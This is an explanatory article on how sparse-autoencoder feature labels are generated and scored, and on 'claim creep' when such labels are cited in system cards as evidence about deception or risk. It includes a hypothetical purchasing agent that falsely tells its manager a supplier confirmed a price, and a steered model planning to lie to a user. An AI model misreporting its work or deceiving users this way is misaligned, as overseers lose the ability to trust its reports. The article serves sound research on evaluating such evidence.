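# Claim creep from exploratory feature labels to safety evidence

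## How features in a language model get their labels

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary words, of one component of a language model's internal activity, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "legal representation". A second language model usually writes the labels, because a single model can yield millions of components, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers then use the labels to search the model's internals, as a reader uses a book's index.

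A label written for browsing sometimes reappears in a system card or safety case as evidence about a model's intentions or risk, although nobody has run the checks needed for that use. This is an example of claim creep, the use of a finding to support a stronger claim or a more important decision than anyone checked it for. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risk assessment. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

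### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. They encode the information the model has computed from the text so far. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers.

Single neurons in a language model are mostly hard to interpret from the texts that activate them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that the same neuron is active in contexts that have little to do with one another. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) base their work in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. On this view, a model represents a concept as a direction in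 the space of activations, which is a particular mixture of many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions almost at right angles to each other, so a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons, with each neuron contributing to many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

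fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation, a list of D numbers, and eᵢ is a list of D weights that the encoder has learned for feature i. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The offset bᵢ is another learned number, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose D is 2, the weights are (1, −1) and the offset is −0.5. An activation of (3, 1) gives 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the feature is active with strength 1.5. An activation of (1, 3) gives −2.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature is inactive.

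The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

F is the number of features in the dictionary, dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, c is a learned constant, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training reduces both the squared distance between x and x̂ and a penalty, which is λ times the sum of fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ over all features. Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of dᵢ, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Because the penalty grows with the total activity of the features, training makes them sparse, leaving nearly all of them at zero for any given token.

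Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One live feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

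This training gives each feature a number and a direction, but no name. The bridge feature, for example, was number 31,164,353. A person or a model then has to look at what the feature responds to and describe it in words.

### Writing the label

Paulo and colleagues built a representative open-source pipeline for labelling features. It first runs the model and its SAE over a large sample of text, in this case 10 million tokens of web data in pieces of 256, and records where each feature is active. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, on average 15% of the features in a layer were never active in the sample, so the labelling model had no examples of them to describe.

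For each feature, the pipeline then takes 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marks the tokens on which the feature is active, and lists how strongly it is active on each. Many pipelines show only the excerpts with the strongest activity, and the choice of excerpts changes the label. For one feature, the top excerpts led to a label about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. Excerpts from the feature's whole range led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this broader label predicted the feature's activity much better. But for another feature, the top excerpts gave a clear label about food and leftovers, while excerpts from the whole range gave a vague one about prepositions and articles that predicted activity hardly better than chance.

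In the last step, a language model called the explainer reads the excerpts and writes a description. Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer to keep its answer short, allow it to leave out uninformative examples, and forbid it to list possible interpretations. These instructions are sensible for building an index, but they produce a label that gives a single interpretation with no sign of doubt, even when the excerpts had no clear pattern.

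The text shown to the explainer also limits what it can identify. Some features relate more to the word the model is about to produce than to the text it has just processed. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers". In every excerpt, the token right after the feature's peak was "8", and a newer method that shows the explainer those following tokens produced the label "say 8". Lin, who created the interpretability website Neuronpedia, also acknowledges that automatic labelling often describes features inaccurately.

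Neuronpedia's page for its *np_acts-logits-general* method lists recent labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. Some, such as "browser developer tools" and "garnishes or decorations", look usable. Another is the single letter "M", and one entry contains a long, unfinished passage of Gemini's working notes instead of a label.

### Scoring the label

People cannot judge millions of labels one by one, so another language model scores them. OpenAI researchers introduced an early method, simulation, in 2023. The scoring model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This is slow and expensive. Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests that treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier, and the two most widely used are detection and fuzzing.

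In detection, the scorer reads the label and some short texts, and answers for each text whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text carry marks, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page gives the formula for the fuzzing score:

score = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

The true positive rate is the share of active examples that the scorer accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of inactive examples that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1. Neuronpedia's version uses 100 active and 100 inactive examples and places the marks in the inactive ones at random.

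To see how the tests differ, suppose a feature is active on kitchen tools with a blade, but the explainer has labelled it "kitchen tools". Bold type shows the marks used for fuzzing; the detection scorer does not see these marks.

| Text | Feature active? | Detection answer | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The **knife** slipped off the board. | yes | yes | yes |
| Run the **peeler** down the carrot. | yes | yes | yes |
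| A **cleaver** hung by the door. | yes | yes | yes |
| The **mandoline** was still wet. | yes | no | no |
| She stirred the **soup** with a ladle. | no | yes | no |
| The train **to** Leeds left late. | no | no | no |
| Rain fell **all** night. | no | no | no |
| Their lawyer asked for **a** delay. | no | no | no |

The scorer treats the mandoline, a vegetable slicer, as a musical instrument and wrongly rejects it in both tests. In detection, it also wrongly accepts the ladle because a ladle is a kitchen tool. Detection therefore gives (3/4 + 3/4)/2 = 0.75. Fuzzing gives (3/4 + 4/4)/2 = 0.875 because the mark in the fifth text happened to fall on "soup", which the scorer correctly rejected. The fuzzing score therefore doesn't reflect that the label is too broad.

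Detection scoring revealed the error only because one of the inactive texts mentioned a ladle. If that sentence were replaced with another one about trains, the detection score would also rise to 0.875, though the label would be just as wrong. Real scoring runs have the same weakness. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive examples are almost never near misses. Paulo and colleagues warn that such examples cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain setting, and they suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar directions instead.

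The tests can also give very different scores to the same label. One label in Paulo and colleagues' study, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could identify the right verbs when they were marked, but the label was too vague about context for it to pick out the right sentences. Typical labels scored around 0.75 on both tests, against 0.51 for labels assigned at random. When people rated a sample of labels against texts, fuzzing scores agreed best with their ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69. That is reasonable for a filter, but the score and a human reader's judgment would still differ on many individual labels.

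Another problem with stored scores is that a rule that ignores the label can sometimes match them. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model. The excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the active ones the feature's peak is on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the scoring code, and under a different assumption about where they fell in the inactive examples, the rule scored only 0.880, a lead that could be due to chance. The models don't seem to have used the same shortcut, since they rarely agreed with the rule on the few items it got wrong, so their scores may well reflect the labels. But a score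 of 0.84 means less than it appears to when a rule that ignores the label can match it, and Chen recommends publishing the best such rule's score alongside.

### Feature dashboards

Most people meet feature labels on Neuronpedia, a free, open-source site where users can search over 50 million features and other directions from models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Each feature has its own page, called a dashboard. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* page, the label appears at the top left, and the rest of the dashboard shows the texts on which the feature is most active, some statistics, and the output words that the feature makes more or less likely. Visitors can also type in any sentence to see whether the feature activates. Some labels have a score out of 100. Visitors can vote on labels, add their own, leave comments, and share lists of features.

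A feature's label can mislead readers who don't see the rest of its dashboard. One Neuronpedia dashboard has the label "documentation links and related topics" for a feature active on 0.006% of tokens. The words the feature promotes include "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", which could be headings in a software manual, but "documentation" is among the words it suppresses most. A person who had only the label would probably have guessed that the feature promotes "documentation". Another Neuronpedia dashboard has two automatic labels for the same feature. GPT-4o mini generated "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using a different method, generated "dashboard". The two labels are compatible, but only the first implies that the feature is about code.

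People browse features in several ways. They can search the labels by meaning, so that a query about medicine also finds a label about hospitals. They can enter a text and see which features are most active on it, which does not depend on the labels. They can look at a map, such as the one that Google PAIR, a research group at Google, published of 16,384 Gemma features. It groups the features into clusters and shows a feature's label when a visitor hovers over it. They can also steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs, and watching how the answers change. Steering checks how the feature affects the model's behaviour, whereas reading excerpts shows only where the feature is active.

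### Scale and cost

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has nearly 12 million features, not counting the dead ones. At one minute each, describing them would take one person about a century of full-time work. Automatic labelling is the only practical option at that size, and its cost affects how much checking each label gets.

Labelling costs fell quickly at first. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Those figures are now dated, but they made labelling a whole dictionary affordable for a small research group. Using the same tools, Paulo and colleagues later estimated a cost of $200 per million labels. Scoring the labels by fuzzing, with 100 examples per feature and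 the same family of open model, cost $676 per 100,000 features, more than thirty times as much as writing them. This may help explain why only some labels on Neuronpedia have scores.

More recent figures follow the same pattern. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that labelling all the features in a GPT-2 collection would cost about $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives costs for a more careful method, in which an agent writes a label, invents test cases, measures the feature's real activity on them and revises the label, repeating the cycle four times. This costs $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, 34 times as much as a label written in one go, and up to $0.13 with the strongest models. At those rates, a thousand features would cost between $6 and $130, while the 12 million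 live features mentioned above would cost about $70,000 with the small model and as much as $1.5 million with the strongest. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) call explaining every feature infeasible and propose first finding the features that matter for a given task, then labelling only those.

### Activation verbalizers

Activation verbalizers have been a second widely available source of automatic descriptions since May 2026. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to turn another model's activation into text without using a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), introduced the published method, the natural language autoencoder.

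The method uses two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about the activation. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and predicts the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is close to the original, and also trains the reconstructor to predict more accurately from the verbalizer's text. The reasoning is that if the activation can be recovered from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

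That reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both models on readable summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a passage. The trained verbalizers' output still contains made-up details. For a passage on Korean historical records, it included the name of a specific chronicle that doesn't appear in the passage. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the output for themes and confirming anything important by another method. They could measure how often details were made up only for claims about the input text, because claims about what the model believes or plans can't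 be checked against the text.

A verbalizer describes a single activation, at one token of one text, whereas a feature label is supposed to hold wherever the feature is active. Each description takes around 500 tokens of output, so running a verbalizer on every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Verbalizers can sometimes label features too. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed SAE feature directions to a verbalizer and got passable labels for some of them, though they say they have no idea why this sometimes works.

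### Why browsing can tolerate errors

Neuronpedia's founders, Lin and Bloom (2024), present automatic labels as an aid to exploration, not as findings, in *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*. They concede that the labels are "not currently amazing" and warn that the top-activating texts can mislead, which is why the site lets users try a feature on their own sentences.

Wrong labels in search results do little harm if the researcher checks each feature before using it. Suppose a search for features about refund requests returns twenty results, seven of them with wrong labels. The researcher opens each dashboard, reads a few excerpts, tries a test sentence or two, and discards the seven that don't fit, losing perhaps ten minutes to the wrong labels. A wrong label can also hide a relevant feature from the search, which is harder to notice. Searching by text instead of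 by label recovers some of those features, but a label search that finds nothing is still weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

Verbalizers have been useful in the same way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this lead to the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with untranslated answers. If the lead had been wrong, they would have lost some time searching the data. The evidence for their explanation was the faulty data, which anyone with access could inspect without relying on the verbalizer.

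All of this depends on readers being able to check a label against the feature's dashboard. If a system card gives only the label, its readers cannot do this, so they cannot discard a bad label.

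## When a label is used to support more than it shows

Claim creep happens when a finding is later used in a way that depends on something none of the checks on it could have shown to be false. For a feature label, the finding is usually that a short description fits the texts on which the feature is active, and the check is a label score or a look at the dashboard. The later use might be a sentence in a system card stating that a model showed signs of deception.

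A later use of a label can go beyond the checks done on it by making a stronger claim, as when "active on texts about deception" becomes "the model was trying to deceive". It can also apply the same claim to a more important decision, as when a developer uses a label that was good enough for browsing to decide whether to release a model.

Claim creep can occur even when everyone involved acts reasonably and the final claim is true. For example, a researcher might copy a label into a summary, a colleague shorten the summary, and a manager read the result as a finding about the model. This is claim creep because the evidence cited for the claim would have looked the same if the claim had been false.

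"Claim creep" is not a standard term in interpretability research. *Claim Creep* (Ehstand, 2026), an entry in a personal glossary, uses it for the growth of product claims in marketing copy when AI systems produce variations that nobody checks. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses Koops's definition of a better-known, related term, "function creep", in which a system gradually expands beyond its original mandate without an explicit decision, making the process hard to notice. A tax register that the police start to consult would be an example. Similarly, in claim creep, nobody formally approves a browsing aid as evidence, so there is no obvious moment to ask for further tests. But the tool need not take on a new task, since people can draw larger conclusions from an unchanged label.

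### A chain of claims about one feature

Suppose a company tests a language model as a purchasing agent. In one transcript, the model writes to its manager that a supplier has confirmed a price, although the supplier never replied. A search of the model's features turns up one labeled "deception" that was active while the model wrote that sentence. Someone writing up the test could make any of the claims below, each stronger than the one above it.

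| Claim | New evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on texts about deception. | Fresh texts, including near misses such as sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases |
| It is active on this transcript. | A measurement on the transcript, and a comparison with ordinary transcripts |
| The model represents deception here. | Tests that rule out other readings of the feature in this setting |
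| That representation drives the behaviour. | An intervention on the feature that changes what the model writes |
| The model is deceptive. | Misleading behaviour across many situations that error or role-play can't explain |
| The model is too risky to release. | The rate of the behaviour, the harm it could do, and the strength of the safeguards |

A label score gives some support to the claim in the top row, but it seldom covers texts that are close to the labeled concept without being examples of it. *Case Study*, a web page that grades SAE features by standards from several older sciences, notes that researchers rarely test whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on related texts that involve no deception.

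A feature's activity on the transcript is easy to measure but can easily be misread. The SAE gives a number for each token, so an investigator can see whether the feature was active on the model's own false sentence or on the manager's earlier warning that suppliers bluff. Activity on other transcripts also matters, because if the feature is active in a third of all price negotiations, its activity in this one is no reason for suspicion.

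Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben for whether a model represents a concept. A part of the model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating that part changes the role of the concept in the model's output. In Freiesleben's example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network fails without it at sums it could do before. Ronge and colleagues point out that automatic labels are based only on activity, so they provide evidence only about the first condition.

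Other interpretations of the feature can also fit the evidence. *Case Study* suggests that a feature labeled "deception" might respond to formal language combined with negation. Even a feature that does represent deception might represent it as a topic. In the purchasing transcript, for example, it could represent the possibility that the supplier is lying.

To find out whether the feature drives the behaviour, the investigator has to change the feature. One way is to set it to zero at the false sentence and let the model write that sentence again. If the model still reports a confirmed price, the feature was not necessary for the false report. If the sentence changes, the investigator should try an equally large change in an unrelated direction, since any large enough disturbance can alter the output. Reading the texts on which a feature is active can't reliably replace this experiment.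 In its work on steering, Anthropic found some evidence that those texts don't always predict the feature's effects. Ronge and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's style of steering on Meta's Llama 3.1, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, so one successful intervention is weak evidence about other settings.

A successful intervention also doesn't establish what a feature represents. *When should we trust a latent representation*, a forum post by someone who works on AI safety, describes a hypothetical direction in a model's activations that researchers have named "malicious cyber planning". The direction predicts such planning well, and steering along it can increase the planning or make it disappear. Then somebody finds that it is also active during compiler optimisation and legitimate vulnerability research. The earlier results are still valid, but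 the direction may represent something much broader, such as long-horizon technical reasoning.

Calling the model deceptive attributes a disposition to it, which a single transcript can't establish. The false sentence might be a mistake, if the model misread an earlier message as a confirmation. An investigator would want to know whether the model had the correct information, whether its false reports tend to serve some goal, and whether they recur when the task and wording change. Most of this evidence comes from behaviour, so a feature might help an investigator find the right transcripts but can't replace them.

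The decision about release also depends on how much risk a developer should accept, which cannot be inferred from a feature's activity. A model that makes false reports in one task in ten thousand might be acceptable for many supervised uses. Another model that never deceives anyone might be too dangerous to release because it gives accurate instructions for building weapons.

Small doubts add up along the chain. Suppose a reader accepts the measurements in the top two rows and gives each of the next three claims an 80% chance of being true if the claim before it is true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The phrase "a deception feature was active" hides this drop because readers can take it to mean almost any of the first four claims, and a hurried reader can take it to mean the fifth.

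### What the 2024 paper warned about

Templeton and colleagues warned against several of these steps in May 2024, when they published features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for secrecy, manipulation, "biding time" and "treacherous turns". They wrote that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They thought the existence of such features alone should not change anyone's opinion of how dangerous models are. Models are trained on many stories about betrayal, so we should expect them to have a feature for it.

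Some of the texts behind these labels are ordinary. The texts that most strongly activated the "treacherous turns" feature include a complaint about companies that introduce advertising once they dominate a market, and a remark that a prosecutor need not keep a promise after the accused has confessed. A business discussion could therefore activate this feature even when no AI is plotting anything.

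Templeton and colleagues also asked the model innocuous questions about itself and looked at which features were active. They found features for destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. They urged caution here too, because an active feature about dangerous AI doesn't imply malicious goals. The model might use that feature while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

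Their evidence covered more than when features were active. When they set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, the model planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the feature can influence behaviour, although at a strength well above any they had seen it reach on its own. They still said they had not shown that any feature was useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. They used automatic labels to speed up searches and compared the labels to variable names. A variable name helps a programmer find the right line of code, but a misleading name doesn't change how the program runs.

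Because these warnings take several paragraphs and the label "treacherous turns" is only two words, a later document can repeat the label without the warnings, even if no one intends to mislead.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, usually pictured as rungs of a ladder. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this ladder to interpretability. Their main rule is that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

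Association, the first rung, concerns what occurs together. Suppose the company has 1,000 purchasing transcripts, and the "deception" feature is active in 100 of them. Of those 100, 30 contain a false report. Of the other 900, 45 do. Then

P(false report | feature active) = 30/100 = 0.30

P(false report) = 75/1,000 = 0.075

False reports are four times as common when the feature is active as they are overall, so the feature predicts them. But it needn't cause them. Perhaps when a supplier doesn't reply, the model considers whether the supplier is bluffing, which activates the feature, and separately invents the missing answer.

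Intervention, the second rung, is about what happens when someone changes the feature. The company reruns the 100 transcripts with the feature set to zero, which Pearl writes as do(feature = 0). If 30 of them still contain a false report, the silent suppliers better explain the false reports. If the number falls to 12, the feature influences how often the model makes false reports, at least in transcripts like these.

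A counterfactual, the third rung, is a claim about a single case, such as that this false report would have been true if the feature had been inactive. The average over 100 transcripts doesn't establish that. Rerunning this one transcript with the same prompt and the same random choices, but with the feature set to zero, brings the investigator closer. But Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual also requires a decision about what else to hold fixed. Other features may react when this one is set to zero, and the result can depend on whether the investigator lets them. They consider it an open research question when an intervention on activations amounts to a true counterfactual.

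Joshi and colleagues then list in a table what common methods show and how people usually interpret the results. For automatic labels, the evidence is an association, since the description predicts when the feature is active on texts held back for testing. People usually take this to mean that the feature corresponds to the concept named in the description, a claim that Joshi and colleagues place on the third rung. The evidence for circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) starts on a higher rung than association, because researchers disable the components and measure the effect. As with their labels, SAE features are usually taken to show more than the evidence supports. Training shows that a dictionary rebuilds the activations well with few active features, but people usually conclude that the features are the one correct set of concepts.

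A claim about meaning may not belong on the third rung, because it isn't obviously a claim about what would have happened in a single case. Other researchers might require only good interventions and a search for rival interpretations. A label tested only against texts would still fall short of that standard, because it has no evidence from interventions.

### How often the wording exceeds the method

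Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers word their claims at a higher rung than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 and recorded the rung of the method and the rung of the wording for each claim. In the codebook, "predicts" and "activates on" counted as association, "mediates" and "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. The gap was the rung of the wording minus the rung of the method, or zero if the wording was on a lower rung.

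Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%). In 76 cases the gap was one rung, typically because a paper described the result of an intervention with language such as "performs" or "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two rungs, which is possible only when a paper describes an observational result in counterfactual terms. Only 36 claims in the study rested on observational methods, so well over half of them had the largest possible gap. Feature labels belong in this group, but 36 claims is a small sample. Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so a lack of space does not explain them.

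The headline figure depends a good deal on the rater. When seven language models rated all 186 claims again with the same codebook, the share with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models reached 0.66 for the method but only 0.56 for the wording, which is below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. People checked 43 claims against the 12 papers they came from and corrected 16% of them, mostly because the claim's location in the paper was wrong.

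The codebook's treatment of verbs is also a problem. It counts "encodes" as counterfactual even in a cautious phrase such as "may encode", though many researchers use the word only to mean that a concept can be read from the activations. Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about this, since their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. When they stopped counting 12 of the gaps as gaps because they rested only on conventional phrasing, the rate fell to 47%. They conclude that 47% to 54% of claims carry elevated language, but that range is too narrow given how much the seven models differed. It is safer to say that the pattern is common and its exact frequency unknown. Joshi and colleagues also insist that the figure measures how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

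A smaller audit by Lin and Liu (2026), in a different paper also titled *Position*, supports the same conclusion. They looked at how ten well-known interpretability papers support causal claims. Five offered a performance measure as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more did so with some caveats. The other two, both critiques of method, kept performance separate from causal support. The 2024 paper by Templeton and colleagues is among the five. Its many warnings mostly concern later claims in the chain, about deceptive or dangerous models, while Lin and Liu object to an earlier assumption, that the dictionary recovers the features the model really uses. They cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one. A label may therefore name something that a different dictionary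 for the same model doesn't contain.

The audit is limited because Lin and Liu picked its ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and found no section on such assumptions in any of them. But they worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention such a section.

Both audits examined wording inside research papers. Neither traced a claim from a paper into a safety assessment, so they can't be used to estimate how often claim creep happens. But they suggest that someone who accurately copies a sentence from an interpretability paper may still be repeating a claim that goes beyond the paper's evidence.

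### Checking a label against its own texts

The most natural way to check a label is to see whether it fits the top-activating texts on the dashboard. It nearly always does, because the explainer wrote it to fit those texts. *Case Study* calls this confirmation, and reserves "corroboration" for support from an independent method.

Suppose the top texts for a feature are all about witnesses who lie in court, and the explainer labels the feature "deception". The label "courtroom testimony" would fit those texts equally well, but the two labels imply different predictions about which other texts activate the feature.

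| Text | Prediction from "deception" | Prediction from "courtroom testimony" |
|---|---|---|
| A witness lies under oath. | active | active |
| A witness truthfully describes an accident. | inactive | active |
| A trader hides a loss from her partners. | active | inactive |
| A cook lists the ingredients of a soup. | inactive | inactive |

The dashboard contains only texts like those in the top row, so a reader could go through hundreds of them without learning which label is right. Checking the feature on the texts about the truthful witness and the dishonest trader would quickly show which one is.

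Label scores are less circular because they use texts that the explainer has not seen. They can still miss the difference if the sample has few near misses, such as the truthful witness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *DECODE* that language models both write and grade the labels, so errors can stay hidden when no person checks. A grader that associates courtrooms with lying, as the explainer did, will miss the error.

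A better check tests a prediction that could fail. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) treats a label about content as a prediction that the feature will respond to that content however it is written. The study selects features that are active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels describe content. It then tests each feature on further versions of the sentence and counts any failure to respond as a miss. The explainer's input did not include these versions, so a response to them is evidence for the label. The test covers only half of what a label should predict, because a feature that responds to every version of a sentence might also respond to many sentences on other subjects.

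*Case Study* proposes other results that would count against a "deception" label. Steering along the feature might not increase deceptive outputs, or a second SAE trained from a different random starting point might contain no similar feature. Most papers don't state such conditions in advance.

The same circular reasoning can occur when people interpret a transcript. An investigator reads an ambiguous exchange, sees that the "deception" feature was active, and concludes that the model was being deceptive. A month later, a colleague cites that exchange as a case in which the feature correctly detected deception, even though the investigator's conclusion relied on the feature's label. To avoid this, someone has to judge the transcript without knowing which features were active.

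### Related errors and hard cases

A label that was wrong from the start is a different problem from claim creep, which is a fault in how a label is used. The "citation numbers" feature actually prepared the model to write an "8", so its label was wrong whether or not anyone ever cited it. The two problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. Better labelling would make wrong labels less common, but it would not stop people from treating an accurate description of a feature's activity as an account of a model's motives.

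Anchoring is an error of judgement in which a first description influences how someone reads everything afterwards. Kim and colleagues observed it when three interpretability researchers each used their system to judge labels for a dictionary of 16,384 Gemma features. One researcher read the machine-written descriptions before the texts. For a feature described as "missing", this researcher looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description, then reversed the judgement after noticing that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The same researcher reversed two more judgements for similar reasons, while the other two, who read the texts first, reversed none. With only three people, this is more an anecdote than a measurement, but it is still a reason to let people who recheck a label form their own view before they see it. Anchoring weakens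 such checks, but it is a separate problem from using a label to support more than it shows, and either can occur without the other.

Reusing a label is not claim creep if the label supports no more than it did before. For example, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, prints feature labels to help readers follow its tables. It uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check and calls its labels "anchors", not definitive names.

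Claim creep can happen even when a label is correct. For example, extensive tests might show that a feature is active on deception and on nothing else, and a system card might then cite its activity as proof that the model intended to mislead its users. The tests measured only the feature's activity, so they do not show intent. This kind of claim creep is probably the hardest to notice, because anyone who rechecks the label will find that it is correct.

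Rechecking a label before citing it justifies the new use only if the check matches that use. In the purchasing example, suppose the team tests the feature on fresh texts, including near misses, and finds that it responds to deception as a topic. The team can then justifiably report that finding, but the same test doesn't show that the feature caused the false statement. Calling a label "validated" tells readers little unless the authors also say what they validated it for.

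Using "no deception feature was active" as reassurance relies on the strong assumption that such a feature would have been active if the model had been deceptive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the feature is active in 40 of those and in 45 of the 900 honest ones. It is inactive in the other 915 transcripts, of which 60 are deceptive, so seeing no activation lowers the chance of deception only from 10% to about 6.6%. In practice, nobody may know what share of deceptive transcripts activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues reported that they found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present than to measure whether the concept is present when the feature responds. The relevant feature may also have a different label or be missing from the dictionary.

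In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist asked about the system card for Claude Opus 4: wouldn't Anthropic have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive and misaligned? nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was like that, but said that very little of this doubt came from evidence in the card. The same question can test any reassuring statement about a feature. For example, a feature's inactivity is not evidence of honesty if the feature would probably have been inactive in a deceptive model too.

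General statements about interpretability fall outside the definition of claim creep because they name no particular finding whose tests a reader could compare with the claim. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK Parliament that recent advances had resolved the problem of AI models being "black boxes". This was false, as one of the firm's partners later conceded, but it was a statement about the whole field. If the firm had cited a specific set of feature labels as proof that people can now follow a model's reasoning, that would have been claim creep, and a reader could have shown it by looking up what the researchers had tested.

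### Does a useful signal need an agreed meaning?

Some researchers think this concern with meaning is misplaced. Joshi and colleagues discuss the pragmatic approach that Nanda and colleagues argued for in 2025, in which researchers judge a method by its results on measurable tasks chosen to stand in for the real goal. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a feature "really" represents deception, as long as it helps people catch bad behaviour.

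Some uses of a feature don't depend on whether its label is accurate. Suppose reviewers read 500 transcripts in which a feature was active and 500 chosen at random, without knowing which are which, and find serious problems in 60 of the first group and 5 of the second. The company should then use the feature to decide which transcripts its staff read. The feature would work equally well for this if it were labeled "deception", "courtroom testimony" or "number 4,071", because the company is relying only on how often transcripts with the feature active contain serious problems, which the reviewers measured.

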